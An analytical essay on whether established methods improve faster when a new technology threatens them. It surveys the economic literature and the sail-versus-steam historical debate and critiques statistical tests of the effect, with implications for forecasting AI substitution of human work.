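# Whether existing methods improve when AI competes with them, and what that means for forecasts of substitution

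## What counts as an old method improving under threat

The sailing ship effect occurs when an established method improves faster because a new technology threatens to replace it. The name refers to nineteenth-century merchant sailing ships. S. C. Gilfillan in 1935 and W. H. Ward in 1967 wrote that these ships improved most just when steamships were displacing them, but historians have since disputed that account. Economists and management scholars applied the idea to other industries, rather loosely at first. De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2021), in *The 'sailing-ship effect' as a technological principle*, note that earlier writers took the effect for granted and never properly defined it.

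The *incumbent method* is the way people carry out a task before a new technology arrives, such as human translation, the petrol engine or the physics-based weather model. The *challenger* is the new technology that could replace it. In *Predicting one type of technological motion?*, Filatrella and De Liso (2019) use the term "sailing-ship effect" only for improvements to the old technology that are intentional and caused by the challenger's emergence. Company records may show that an improvement was intentional, but it is much harder to establish that the challenger caused it.

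Forecasts of when AI will take over a kind of work or replace a kind of software usually compare an AI system with a *human baseline*, the level of human performance, speed or cost that the system has to match. If illustrators or the makers of conventional software get better once AI competes with them, a forecaster who treats the baseline as fixed will predict too early a date for AI to overtake them. Filatrella and De Liso show this with two rising curves, one for each technology. The new technology overtakes the old one at time t₁ if the old one does not respond, and at a later time t₂ and a higher level of performance if it does. When the old technology responds, the *substitution curve*, which plots the challenger's share of use over time and is usually S-shaped, rises later or less steeply.

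Replacement times vary a great deal. *Innovation ecosystems and the pace of substitution* covers ten generations of the equipment that prints circuit patterns on computer chips. Some generations dominated the market after one year, others took ten years, and some never dominated, even though conditions in the industry stayed much the same. The study attributes a significant part of this variation to how the old and new technologies, along with their suppliers and components, affected one another.

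### A difference between two rates

Improvement after a challenger's arrival proves nothing by itself, because most methods in use were improving already. The comparison that counts is with the *counterfactual trend*, the rate at which the incumbent method would have improved had the challenger never appeared:

sailing ship effect = actual rate of improvement − counterfactual trend

Suppose an existing method improved by 3 percent a year before the challenger appeared and by 5 percent a year afterwards. The challenger's effect is 2 percentage points a year if the method would otherwise have kept improving at 3 percent. The effect is zero if a new material or a change in the law would have raised the rate to 5 percent anyway. If the method was close to its physical limits and would have slowed to 1 percent, the effect is 4 points, twice the observed increase.

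Filatrella and De Liso's model of two competing firms includes a slowdown of that last kind. Each unit of research money buys less progress as performance P approaches its ceiling Pᴹ. The multiplier, exp(−Pᴹ/(Pᴹ − P)), is about 0.37 when performance is far below the ceiling, 0.14 at the halfway point and less than 0.0001 at nine tenths. The threat may therefore account for much of a mature method's progress even if the method only keeps up its old pace.

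The same model also shows how much depends on the assumed counterfactual. In the model, a firm without a rival spends nothing on research, so the old technology would never have improved without the challenger, and every later improvement counts as a sailing ship effect. Few real industries have done so little to improve before a challenger arrived, and anyone who applies the assumption to them will find the effect almost everywhere.

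Nobody can observe the counterfactual trend, so researchers must estimate it. They can extend the earlier trend forward, but this works badly if something else changed at about the same time. Or they can use *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in a group exposed to the challenger with the change in a less exposed one. If the exposed producers speed up by 4 points and the others by 3, the estimated effect is 1 point, provided the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. Simple before-and-after accounts have a poor record. Howells (2002), in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*, re-examined two cases that other scholars had treated as models of the effect and found it in neither. Howells concluded that people who know histories of substitution only superficially can easily misread them, and that the effect, if it occurs, is probably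 rare.

### Five sources of apparent improvement

Furr and Snow (2024), in *Technology Counteroffensive Strategies*, describe how firms respond to a substitute by extending the old technology, building hybrids of old and new, or withdrawing to niches where the old technology still has an advantage. Each of these responses can make an incumbent method look better, as can a price cut or progress unrelated to the challenger.

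*Deliberate improvement* is extra effort or investment in the existing method in response to the threat. This is the classic sense of the sailing ship effect. Filatrella and De Liso give the example of data transmission, where firms improved cables and modems as optical fibre emerged.

*Borrowing* is improvement with parts or knowledge taken from the challenger, which much of the literature calls spillover. For example, Furr and Snow (2015) studied carburettors, the mechanical devices that once mixed fuel and air in car engines. *Intergenerational Hybrids* reports that carburettor makers who built hybrids with the succeeding technology applied knowledge from it to the old product. Borrowing does not require a threat, since engineers can also copy ideas from a product that poses no threat to their own. If producers borrow only because they fear replacement, the gain counts as part of the sailing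 ship effect; otherwise it is an unintended benefit of the new technology.

*Retreat* means moving the incumbent method to uses or customers where the challenger is weaker. Adner and Snow (2010), in *'Old' Technology Responses to 'New' Technology Threats*, contrast it with "racing", which means fighting the new technology by improving the old one's performance. They argue that retreat can be a rational choice rather than a sign of managerial failure. One of their examples, which Klein (2009) repeats in *Niche Markets for Obsolete Technologies*, is the one-way pager, which remained popular in hospitals because its low-powered signal interferes less with medical equipment.

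When an old method loses its weaker uses to a challenger, its average score can rise even though the method has not improved. This is a *selection effect*. Suppose a method scores 80 in one use and 40 in another, with equal amounts of work in each, so its average is 60. If the challenger takes over the second use, the average rises to 80. Even if the method's score in the remaining use fell to 75, its average would still rise by 15 points. The only way to detect this effect is to compare scores within the same use before and after the takeover.

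In American steel, minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces, challenged the older integrated mills, which make steel from iron ore. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2013), in *Reallocation and Technology*, used census records of individual plants from 1963 to 2002. By the end of that period, the surviving integrated mills were on average as productive as the minimills. The plant records suggest that this recovery was driven by weak integrated plants closing in the product lines where minimills competed with them, and by production shifting to the stronger plants, rather than by improvement inside the plants. Someone who saw only the averages could have mistaken this for an old technology improving under pressure.

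*Price or wage cuts* make an incumbent method harder to displace without improving it. Between 1982 and 1984, as steel minimills gained ground in bars and ingots, the prices of those products fell by ten percent more than the price of sheet, which integrated mills still dominated. Cheaper production explains some of the long decline in steel prices, but markups, the margin of price over cost, also fell by half across the industry in forty years. Where people do the work, the equivalent is lower pay, as when an illustrator halves a fee to compete with an image generator.

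Finally, an old method may make *progress that would have come anyway*. *The legend about sailing ship effects* describes carmakers who kept refining conventional engines and moved only marginally towards electric drives, and it treats this as a possible sailing ship effect. But it also lists limits on carbon emissions and public demand for sustainability among the pressures on carmakers. Those pressures would have favoured cleaner petrol engines even without an electric rival, so some of the refinement would have happened anyway.

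For a forecaster the sources have different consequences:

| Source | Does the method itself get better? | Is the threat the cause? | Can it delay replacement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate improvement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Borrowing | Yes | Sometimes; the challenger always supplies the means | Yes |
| Retreat | Not by itself | Yes | Only in the uses that remain |
| Price or wage cuts | No | Often | Yes, until producers can cut no further |
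| Progress that would have come anyway | Yes | No | Yes, but a forecaster can project it from the earlier trend |

### Why a threat can raise or lower investment

In economic theory, a threatened producer may try harder or less hard to innovate. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) trace this disagreement to the 1940s in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*. Joseph Schumpeter argued that competition discourages innovation by reducing the profits that reward it. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a firm weighs its profits after innovating against those it already earns, so a secure monopolist has less to gain from innovating than a firm that earns little. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery added that a monopolist has a reason to innovate before a newcomer does. Two rivals together usually earn less than one monopolist, so the monopolist loses more by letting the newcomer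 in than the newcomer gains by entering.

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) combines these incentives in one model, in which two firms make the same product. Suppose a firm one step ahead in technology earns 10 a year and the firm behind it earns nothing. Two firms at the same level earn 5 each if they collude as far as possible and nothing if they compete fully. Pulling ahead of a level rival then adds 5 a year under collusion and 10 under full competition, so competition gives level firms more reason to do research. It gives the firm that is behind less reason, because catching up adds 5 a year under collusion but brings no immediate profit under full competition, only a chance of getting ahead later.

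In the simplest version of the model, laggards cannot copy for free. A firm level with its rival does research at rate n₀ = √(2Δπ), and a laggard does so at rate √(n₀² + 2π) − n₀, where π is the leader's profit as a share of the market and Δ measures competition, from ½ (full collusion) to 1 (no collusion). For an innovation that halves production costs, π is 0.5. Moving from the weakest competition to the strongest raises the level firm's rate from 0.71 to 1.00 and lowers the laggard's from 0.52 to 0.41.

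Strong competition also leaves more industries with a leader and a laggard. Across a whole economy, innovation can therefore rise with competition and then fall, in an inverted U. Aghion and Bloom's team found that shape in the patents of 311 British firms between 1973 and 1994. Innovation peaked where profits, after the cost of capital, were about 5 percent of sales. The team used privatisations, the European single market and competition rulings to separate the effect of competition on innovation from the effect of innovation on competition. Griffith and Van Reenen judge that the inverted U has held up "reasonably well", though they also cite a negative relationship in American data and a positive one in Spanish data.

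*The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity* (Aghion, Blundell and colleagues, 2007) comes closer to the case of a new challenger than research on competition among existing firms does. It examines how 5,161 British establishments responded when foreign firms opened new plants in their industries between 1987 and 1993. The study measured each industry's distance from the technological frontier by comparing its productivity with that of the same industry in the United States. One standard deviation more entry raised the incumbents' later productivity growth by 2 percentage points a year in industries close to the frontier and by 0.7 points at the median distance, but lowered it by 0.6 points in industries far behind. These differences are large, since average growth was only about 1 percent. Patents followed the same pattern, so the incumbents near the frontier probably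 did not merely copy the newcomers.

A foreign plant with better techniques is a milder threat than a technology that makes incumbents' equipment or training worthless, so the British figures should not be applied directly to AI. But incumbents' response to AI probably also depends on how far behind it they are. Producers invest while they can still hope to win, and a challenger that improves quickly may leave them little time to do so.

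A shrinking market weakens the incentive further. An improvement that costs 100 and earns 20 a year pays for itself in five years, so the producer loses money if the challenger takes the market in four. In Filatrella and De Liso's model, too, research spending drops to zero once further improvement costs more than it brings in. The same calculation applies to a student considering spending three years learning to illustrate. With skilled work, there is also no single owner who collects the return on improving it, so each worker decides alone how much training is still worthwhile. Models of firms leave out this difficulty.

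### Three questions for any supposed case

Theory allows either answer, so the evidence has to come from particular cases. Anyone who claims to have found the sailing ship effect in one must answer three questions.

One test is whether the old method's performance rose above its earlier trend. This requires measurements from before the challenger appeared, taken for the same uses as the later ones. If the record starts when the challenger arrived, even a steep improvement could be a continuation of the earlier trend.

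Even when an old method does start improving faster, the cause may be borrowed parts or a change in regulation rather than competition. Evidence about motives and timing helps identify the cause, such as when producers raised their research spending and whether producers who didn't face the challenger did the same.

The speed of replacement does not show whether the old method improved. An old method can improve and still lose its users as quickly as forecast if the new one improves faster. It can also keep users without improving if switching is difficult. *Gaining Steam* (Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) found that barriers to switching slowed the spread of steam power in American mills. Few mills that already ran on waterpower changed over, and many small new mills opened with waterpower and then became locked into it.

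## Sailing ships and steamships: the claim and the historians' objections

In *Inventing the Ship* (1935), a history of ship technology, Gilfillan called the sailing ship's late improvement "paradoxical, but on examination logical", because the steamer had partly caused it. Ward named the effect in 1967, in the bulletin of the Institute of Physics and the Physical Society. According to Ward, sailing ships improved more in the fifty years after the introduction of the steamship than in the previous three hundred, which implies an average yearly rate more than six times the earlier one.

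The claim depends heavily on when the fifty years begin. Robert Fulton started carrying passengers by steamboat on the Hudson River in 1807, subsidised steamers began taking British mail across the Atlantic after 1838, and steamships became practical for long-distance freight only in the 1860s. Most of the large iron sailing ships were built too late to fall within fifty years of 1807, but they do fall within fifty years of 1838. The average rate of improvement over three centuries is also a poor estimate of how fast sailing ships would have improved without steam, because progress may have sped up before the first steamboat.

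The claim spread through writing on innovation and management. Howells cites the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, the consultant Richard Foster and the management scholar James Utterback among those who presented the effect as a significant source of innovation. In an earlier version of the paper, Howells noted that Rosenberg thought the effect common enough to justify rethinking how competition works. Mendonça (2013), in *The “sailing ship effect”*, objects that later writers often repeated the story of the ships as if nobody doubted it, then used it as evidence for a general rule about new technologies.

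### Coal and the break-even distance

Wind was free, but a steamship's owner had to buy coal and give up cargo space to carry it. *Break-Even Distance between Sail and Steam, 1850-1890* estimates that a steamship of 1855 needed about 40 percent of its cargo space for the coal to cross the Atlantic, which made the voyage unprofitable. Engineers reduced coal consumption with higher boiler pressures and the compound engine, which uses the same steam twice, first in a high-pressure cylinder and then in a larger one. *Technological transitions as evolutionary reconfiguration processes* (Geels, 2001) reports that compound engines could cut fuel consumption by 60 percent. On the same crossing, that saving would reduce the space needed for coal from 40 to 16 percent, leaving room for 40 percent more cargo.

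The *break-even distance* is the longest voyage on which a steamship could compete with a sailing ship for freight. The economic historian C. Knick Harley estimated when steam became competitive on particular routes, and Geels reproduces the dates:

| Approximate date | Trade | Distance in miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1855 | Northern Europe | 500 |
| 1865 | Mediterranean fruit and cotton | Up to 3,000 |
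| 1870 | North Atlantic grain | 3,000 |
| 1870 | Bombay, through the Suez Canal | 6,200 |
| 1875 | New Orleans cotton | 5,000 |
| 1880 | Calcutta, through the Suez Canal | 8,200 |
| 1895 | Grain and ore from the American west coast | 13,500 |

The Suez Canal opened in 1869 and favoured steamships, because its winds were weak and variable. Elsewhere, the distance over which steamships could compete with sailing ships grew mainly as engines used less coal. *Coal and Canvas* (Kaukiainen, 2004) cites Harley's figures, which put the cost of moving a million ton-miles of cargo by steam in the early 1870s at £100 on a voyage of 1,000 miles, £111 on one of 5,000 and £114 on one of 10,000. Steamships carrying bulk cargo took about a quarter of a century to advance from medium to very long routes.

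Steamships won mail and first-class passengers early because these customers paid for speed and punctuality. Merchants also paid extra for fast delivery of tea, which lost quality on the voyage, so in 1866 Alfred Holt's steamship *Agamemnon* could compete on the route to China around the Cape of Good Hope, far beyond the usual range for steam freight. In *From Sail to Steam*, Galofré-Vilà, Bogart and Álvarez-Palau (2025) used records of nearly 70,000 voyages to Barcelona between 1795 and 1915 to estimate that steam cut travel times by 61 to 70 percent. Making a sailing ship a third faster would have cut its travel time by only 25 percent.

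Emigrants switched from sail to steam at very different times depending on the route. Hatton (2025), in *Migration to Australia, the Transition from Sail to Steam*, reports that steamships carried 1 percent of passengers arriving in New York in 1852, 45 percent in 1864 and 97 percent in 1873. Among passengers to Queensland, the share was 0.4 percent in the 1870s and 75 percent in the 1880s. Ships bound for Australia had no coaling stations in the 6,000 miles beyond the Cape. Across the whole British merchant fleet, steamships made up 4.7 percent of tonnage in 1850, 16.6 percent in 1869 and 51 percent in 1883.

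### How sailing ships changed, and why

Geels regards the sailing ship effect as obvious in this case and describes several improvements as defences against steam. Builders moved from wooden hulls to composite ones, with wooden planks on an iron frame, and then to all-iron hulls. By 1870 an iron sailing ship had twice the cargo space for its tonnage. Hulls became longer and carried more masts and sail. The *Thomas W. Lawson*, a steel schooner of 1902, was 117 metres long and fast, but it was hard to manoeuvre and capsized at anchor in a gale in 1907. Machinery for tasks such as handling the rigging let owners sail with about 30 percent of the former crew.

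Several of these changes had causes other than competition from steam. Wooden ships were nearing a practical limit of 275 to 300 feet, beyond which the hull was too weak along its length. Timber was also becoming scarce and expensive in Britain, where iron became cheaper than timber in the 1860s. In the United States timber stayed cheaper than iron, and American builders kept using wood even though their ships faced the same competition from steamships. This contrast suggests that the price of materials contributed more to the change to iron than competition from steam did. The comparison is rough, however, because the American Civil War also destroyed about 40 percent of the country's sea-going tonnage.

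Builders of sailing ships partly borrowed the iron hull from steamship builders. Heavy engines bent wooden hulls and screw propellers shook them, so steamship builders had a strong reason to learn to work with iron. They and others then had to deal with its drawbacks. Iron disturbed the compass until engineers found a reliable correction in 1855, and marine growth fouled iron hulls badly until an effective paint appeared in 1860. Builders of sailing ships could use these solutions whether or not they feared steam. Steam tugs also helped sailing ships by getting them out to sea against wind and tide. Gilfillan's remark that the steamer "partly vouchsafed" the late flowering of sail fits this kind of help at least as well as a response to a threat.

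Sailing ships also improved on a route where they had almost no competition from steam. Hatton reports that emigrant sailing ships took around four months to reach Australia in 1840 and less than three by 1880. Larger iron hulls and the narrower lines of the fast clippers account for most of the gain. Captains also began to take a shorter route far to the south, where the westerly winds were stronger. Geels gives a similar reduction, from 125 days to 92, but mentions it in connection with the charts of winds and currents that the American naval officer Matthew Maury published around 1850. The two explanations overlap, because a captain needed a strong ship to make full use of the southern route. Owners may have ordered better ships for Australia because steamships were taking their Atlantic business, but competition on the Australian route was too slight to explain the improvement.

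The reduction in crews is better evidence for Ward. If owners needed only 30 percent of the men, each sailor handled more than three times as much tonnage as before. Earlier progress was much slower. Tonnage per crew member on ships entering London rose by 50 percent between 1686 and 1766, according to the historian Ralph Davis, cited in *Speed Under Sail, 1750-1830* (Kelly and Ó Gráda 2017). The later change looks like an acceleration that owners sought deliberately. But owners carrying grain or coal under sail also competed on price with other sailing ships, so they would have had reason to cut crews even without steamships.

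Improvement was only one reason sailing ships lasted. As steamships took the shorter routes, owners moved their sailing ships to bulk cargoes such as Indian jute, Chilean nitrate and Californian wheat, for which low cost mattered more than speed. Growing world trade made this shift possible, and Geels credits the shift with prolonging the predominance of sail by more than a decade after 1870.

### Howells: were the two really competing?

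Howells defines the effect as a deliberate acceleration of innovation in the old technology, so a case counts only if producers innovated faster than before and did so to answer the threat. He found no effect in the two model cases, and his brief review of two others suggested the same.

He argues that sailing ships and steamships served different parts of the market in the 1860s and 1870s and so did not compete directly. The rapid progress of sailing ships in those years may have come from rivalry among the firms that ran them. The break-even distances support him on long voyages with bulk cargo. In some trades the two kinds of ship even depended on each other. Sailing ships carried much of the coal that steamships burned far from home, so more steamships meant more work for some sailing ships. *The Collier Problem* quotes an estimate that the P&O line needed 170 sailing colliers to supply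 50 steamships.

Rivalry among sailing firms had produced rapid gains before. The British Post Office's sailing packets, which carried mail and passengers to New York, became only 15 percent faster between 1750 and 1829. Then private American companies entered the trade, with fixed departure dates and ships that carried a lot of sail. Kelly and Ó Gráda (2018) report in *Speed under sail during the early Industrial Revolution* that by 1840 packets could sail about 50 percent faster than in 1750. British mail subsidies for Atlantic steamships had begun only in 1838, so most of this improvement was a response to other sailing ships.

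The argument from separate markets is weaker where the boundary between them was moving. Steam's range for ordinary freight grew from about 500 miles to 3,000 in the ten years after 1855. Someone who ordered a sailing ship for a 5,000-mile route in 1865 had no steam competitor yet, but could expect one within the ship's working life. That owner might have paid for a better ship to stay in business longer, or spent less if they expected to lose the route anyway. To show that the threat mattered, a historian would need evidence of what owners expected when they ordered ships, not just of which routes steamships already served.

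### Mendonça: the order of events

Mendonça combined quantitative evidence with a systematic review of maritime history and concluded that the merchant sailing ship became modern before the steamship was an effective competitor. He therefore found no sailing ship effect in the case it was named after. Damásio and Mendonça (2022), in *Leader-follower dynamics in real historical time*, say steamships became able to carry freight over long distances in the early 1860s. They also cite their own earlier finding that sailing ships made rapid progress in the first half of the nineteenth century, even compared with steamships.

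If he is right about the order, competition from steam in the 1860s cannot have caused improvements that builders made in the 1840s. For example, fast American ships served the China trade from the 1830s, after the British East India Company lost its monopoly there, and the main period of the tea clippers ran from 1840 to 1860. Holt's steamship entered that trade only in 1866. The clipper *Champion of the Seas* averaged 19 knots over a whole day in 1854, a record that stood for 130 years.

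Changes in British law also explain part of the timing. Rules of 1773 for measuring a ship's tonnage had encouraged builders to make hulls deep, flat-sided and slow. Parliament changed the rules in 1836 but made the new ones compulsory only in 1855, and British yards then began to build clippers. The Navigation Acts had reserved much colonial trade for British ships, and their repeal in 1849 opened it to faster American ones. Both changes would have given British builders reasons to improve their designs even without competition from steamships.

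Builders could still have responded to steam before it was a serious competitor, if they expected it to become one. *The evolution of new combinations* (Mendonça, 2023), a study of British steamships, dates the rapid improvement in their performance to between the late 1830s and late 1840s, when iron hulls and screw propellers began to replace wooden hulls and paddle wheels. A well-informed shipbuilder might have foreseen the threat by 1850. But before 1835, most people thought steamships could not work on the oceans, so anticipation can hardly explain earlier progress in ocean-going sailing ships.

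After 1860, many large iron sailing ships and much of the labour-saving machinery appeared when steamships were already competing on routes of 3,000 miles or more. Mendonça's order of events is therefore strong evidence against the claim that competition from steam produced the clippers, but weaker evidence against the same claim about the bulk carriers of the 1870s and 1880s. The case against steam's influence on those later ships has to rest on the other causes, such as cheap iron and the growth of long-distance bulk trade.

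### Sailing speeds before steam

Ward's comparison also assumes that sailing ships had improved little before steam. Many economic historians agreed, including Douglass North in 1968 and Harley in 1988, who treated maritime technology as almost static until the iron steamship. Historians of shipbuilding disagreed, but most measurements were indirect, based on freight charges or how long voyages took, which also depend on how tightly crews packed the cargo or how well captains knew the winds.

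Kelly and Ó Gráda measured speed directly, using more than 280,000 daily logbook entries that climate researchers had collected to reconstruct past weather at sea. Each entry gives a ship's position and the strength and direction of the wind, so they could compare ships of different dates in similar conditions. They also allowed for tonnage, location, time of year and slow wartime convoys. They had 11,988 usable observations for the British East India Company between 1750 and 1829, and 19,717 for the Royal Navy.

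Sailing speeds rose by nearly a third in moderate and strong winds but hardly changed in light winds. In a fresh breeze, an East India Company ship averaged about 4.5 knots in 1750 and gained 0.017 knots a year, or 1.3 knots by 1829. Better sails and rigging contributed, as did stronger, more watertight hulls, because a ship that flexes and rolls less can safely carry more sail.

The 2017 study doubted the common view that copper plating, which kept weeds and barnacles off the hull, explained the improvement. A smoother hull should have helped most in light winds, but the study found no gain there, and speeds had risen steadily instead of jumping in the 1780s, when copper came into wide use. In 2018 the same researchers applied a more flexible statistical method to the same records. Their estimate of the gain for East India Company ships rose to about half, and they now found a jump in the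 1780s, which they attributed to copper. The size of the improvement and copper's part in it remain uncertain, but both estimates indicate substantial progress before steamships could compete on the oceans.

Their results do not show that all sailing ships were improving. Dutch East India Company voyages became only 10 percent shorter between 1595 and 1795. The Royal Navy and the British East India Company also cared less about expense than an ordinary merchant did. On the competitive North Atlantic routes, Harley found that freight rates stayed constant until steamships arrived in the 1850s, and Kelly and Ó Gráda accept this. A merchant there may have had little use for a faster ship that cost more to build. The counterfactual trend therefore depends on which ships are studied and what is measured. The best British ships were getting faster, but Atlantic freight rates were not falling. Measuring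 the effect by freight rates gives a flatter starting trend than measuring it by speed, which makes it easier to find an acceleration later in the century.

### De Liso, Arima and Filatrella: a defence of the concept

De Liso and colleagues defend the effect in cases where people deliberately improved the old technology as a rival emerged. They support it with detailed studies of several contests between old and new technologies, using informal economic theory based closely on historical cases.

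De Liso and colleagues' definition is less strict than Howells's. Suppose builders had lengthened their sailing ships by 10 percent in every decade before steam and did the same in the next decade, this time to keep up with steamships. This would meet De Liso and colleagues' definition because the builders intentionally sought the improvement while a rival was emerging, but it would not meet Howells's because they did not improve their ships any faster than before.

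Filatrella and De Liso's example of cables and optical fibre meets the test of intention, but perhaps not the test of acceleration. Customers wanted faster connections anyway, and modem makers also competed with one another. Meeting Howells's standard would require evidence that modems improved faster because of fibre, for instance from a comparison of firms or countries where fibre was an early threat with others where it was not.

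Howells's standard can be too strict, because a method near its limits may need extra effort just to keep improving at its old pace. Wooden sailing ships were close to such a limit in length, but the price of iron gave builders a reason besides steam to exceed it, and speed records show that British sailing ships were improving before steam threatened them. Sail therefore also fits poorly with Filatrella and De Liso's model, in which the old technology stands still until a challenger appears. In *Is the “sailing-ship effect” misnamed?*, however, De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2023) later applied statistical tests to the ships and reported that the effect was present.

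## Sailing ships and steamships: the statistical tests

If competition from steam made sailing ships improve faster, sailing ships should have tended to improve most soon after steamships did. Checking this requires a yearly series for each kind of ship, using the same measure throughout. Economists usually then look for *Granger causality*. Steam Granger-causes sail if past changes in steam, added to sail's own past, improve the prediction of the present change in sail. The simplest version of the test fits one equation to the data:

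sail growth this year = a + b × sail growth last year + c × steam growth last year + error

If c were 0.2, a year in which steamships grew by 5 percentage points more than usual would raise the growth forecast for sailing ships in the next year by 1 point. The test is whether the estimate of c is too far from zero to be due to chance. Researchers can swap the two series to test for influence in the other direction. They use growth rates because both kinds of ship got larger over the century, and any two rising series look related even if neither affects the other.

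"Causality" is a generous name for this. A falling barometer helps to predict a storm but does not cause it.

### Before 1865

Damásio and Mendonça (2018), in *Modeling insurgent-incumbent dynamics*, applied the test to the British merchant fleet between 1814 and 1865. They took the number and total tonnage of sailing ships and steamships in each year from a standard collection of British historical statistics, and calculated the average size of each kind. They used net tonnage, which measures the space available for cargo. They also included British GDP, because owners order more ships in good years, which could make both series rise together.

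The linear equation showed no influence in either direction. A second model can detect less regular relationships. It sorts the years into five equal groups, from very slow growth to very fast, and uses one year's groups for sail, steam and GDP to predict the next year's. In this model, the growth of sailing ships depended on their own past growth but not on that of steamships. The growth of steamships depended on both, and more strongly on the past growth of sailing ships.

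Damásio and Mendonça interpreted this as evidence that steamships benefited from progress in sailing ships, and they found no evidence that sail responded to steam. This is hard to reconcile with Ward's account. If his fifty years of rapid improvement began with Fulton's steamboat in 1807, they ended in 1857, and steam had no detectable influence on sail for nearly all of that time. The result is consistent with Mendonça's order of events.

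The evidence is fairly weak, and Damásio and Mendonça themselves call it "somewhat elusive". Steamships were few in the early years, so a handful of large new ones could change the average sharply. The linear result may also describe a longer period than the one the paper is about. The years from 1814 to 1865 give 51 growth rates, but the published statistics for choosing how many past years (lags) to include match a sample of 96. The whole century to 1914 would give exactly that number after setting aside four years for the lags.

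### From 1865 to 1914

Damásio and Mendonça (2022) used the same source, measure and control for the years from 1865 to 1914, when steamships were competing on long routes. They calculated 49 growth rates from the 50 yearly averages.

They again began with a linear model, which predicted the growth of sail, steam and GDP from the previous year's growth in all three. The growth of one kind of ship did not help to predict the growth of the other, with p-values of 0.47 and 0.61. A p-value is the probability of finding a link at least this strong if none existed, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The coefficients suggest that 0.61 is the p-value for steam's effect on sail, which was estimated at −0.054 with a standard error of 0.103. If steam grew by an extra 10 percentage points in one year, sail's growth in the next could plausibly fall by as much as 2.5 percentage points or rise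 by as much as 1.5.

Damásio and Mendonça saw several possible reasons for this result. The two technologies might be unconnected, their relationship might not be linear, or steam might affect something other than sail's average growth, such as how much that growth varied. They used the five-group model to investigate further.

With 49 growth rates, each group contains about ten years. The method then counts how often each group came after each other group. If sailing ships grew very fast in four of the ten years that followed very fast growth in steamships, for example, the estimated probability of very fast growth in sail after such a year is 40 percent. Similar counts give the probabilities based on sail's own past and on GDP. The model combines all of them:

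P(sail in group k) ∝ Φ(η₀ + η₁ × p(sail) + η₂ × p(steam) + η₃ × p(GDP))

Each p is the probability of group k according to one set of counts. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weights η determine how much each set of counts contributes to the prediction. Combining the counts this way avoids estimating separate probabilities for all 125 possible combinations of last year's groups, which would require more than fifty years of data.

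Damásio and Mendonça estimated these weights, with standard errors in brackets:

| Growth in the previous year | Weight in predicting sail | Weight in predicting steam |
|---|---|---|
| Sail | 4.66 (2.57) | 7.07 (4.03) |
| Steam | 5.47 (1.96) | 7.89 (3.72) |
| GDP | 4.47 (2.86) | 5.38 (2.69) |

To see what a weight of 5.47 means, suppose sail's own past and GDP give no information, so each assigns 20 percent to every group. If the counts for steam assign 40 percent to very fast growth in sail and 15 percent to each of the other groups, the fitted model gives very fast growth a probability of about 59 percent.

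The only statistically significant weights are the one on steam in the equation for sail and the one on steam's own past in the equation for steam. Damásio and Mendonça conclude that steam was driving both technologies by this time and describe the sailing ship as "on the defensive, reacting to steam". Together with their earlier study, this suggests that the lead passed from sail to steam around 1865.

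The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. Sail's estimated weight in predicting steam is 7.07, which is larger than steam's weight in predicting sail, but it is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.08) because its standard error is also larger. The data are too imprecise to show that sail had stopped influencing steam, or that the influence ran mainly one way.

### A second finding in favour

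In a 2023 statistical analysis, De Liso and colleagues also found the effect in the original case, which they describe as a battle of about sixty years between sail and steam. They write that only one earlier work had studied this battle quantitatively, and that it found no evidence of the effect. The description fits Mendonça's 2013 article. Their count leaves out the two studies by Damásio and Mendonça, although the later one points in the same direction as De Liso and colleagues' result.

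The disagreement with Mendonça may be partly about dates. If the contest lasted sixty years within the nineteenth century, it must have begun by about 1840, some two decades before steamships could carry ordinary freight over long distances. Builders who improved sailing ships in the 1840s and 1850s would then already have been under threat, whereas Mendonça considers those improvements too early to be a response to steamships.

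De Liso and colleagues' own definition requires intention, which measurements of ships do not record. The 2023 article also connects its finding to theories about why old technologies persist, some of which do not involve a response to a threat. A shipyard whose workers and equipment suit sailing ships may keep improving them simply because it knows how. Statistics showing that sailing ships kept improving while steamships spread would fit this explanation as well as they fit Ward's.

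### How much fifty years can show

The weight of 5.47 means that the counts for steam were useful for prediction, but not whether sailing ships sped up or slowed down after steamships improved. The weight would still have been positive if fast years for steamships had regularly come before slow years for sailing ships. That pattern would appear in the counts, but Damásio and Mendonça report only the weights. Their result is therefore compatible with a sailing ship effect and also with its opposite, in which owners gave up on sail as steam advanced. The linear model does estimate a direction, and its estimate of steam's influence on sail was slightly negative.

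The counts are also very small. Two series with five groups each make 25 possible pairs, and 49 growth rates supply only 48 year-to-year transitions, or about two for each pair. The model uses these counts to predict the same years that produced them, which makes any series look informative. If two series were unrelated and fifty transitions were spread evenly over the five groups of each, the counts would still assign an average probability of about 27 percent to the outcome that occurred, when the true figure is 20 percent. This may be why all six weights in the table are positive and fairly large, including those for GDP. Unless the standard errors allow for this problem, they make the link between steam and sail look more certain than it is. One remedy would be to shuffle the order of the years for steam many times, refit the model each time, and see how often chance produces a weight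 as large as 5.47.

Choosing a new model after a null result raises the risk of a false positive. Testing both directions in both models makes four tests, and if they were independent, the probability of at least one false positive at the 5 percent level would be about 19 percent. This objection is less serious than the thin counts. The weight on steam is 2.8 times its standard error (a p-value of about 0.005), which would remain significant after a correction for four tests. Damásio and Mendonça had also used the same five groups in their earlier study, so they did not design the groups to fit the later data.

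Some of the yearly changes may be little more than noise. In the linear model, the estimated effect of steam's past growth on its present growth was −0.50, so slow years tended to follow fast ones. Random errors around a steady trend would produce almost exactly this estimate, because a value that is too high by chance makes growth look fast that year and slow the next. Damásio and Mendonça interpret steam's dependence on its own past as a sign of cumulative learning, but such learning should have made fast years follow other fast years.

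The one-year lag is hard to reconcile with a response to competition. An owner who noticed that steamships were getting larger had to decide on a better sailing ship, find a yard and wait for it to be built. The new ship then joined a fleet of much older ones and changed the average only slightly. A deliberate response would probably take several years to appear in these figures. If sail did follow steam within a year, it is more likely that both kinds of builder were reacting to the same prices or the same demand for cargo space, at slightly different speeds.

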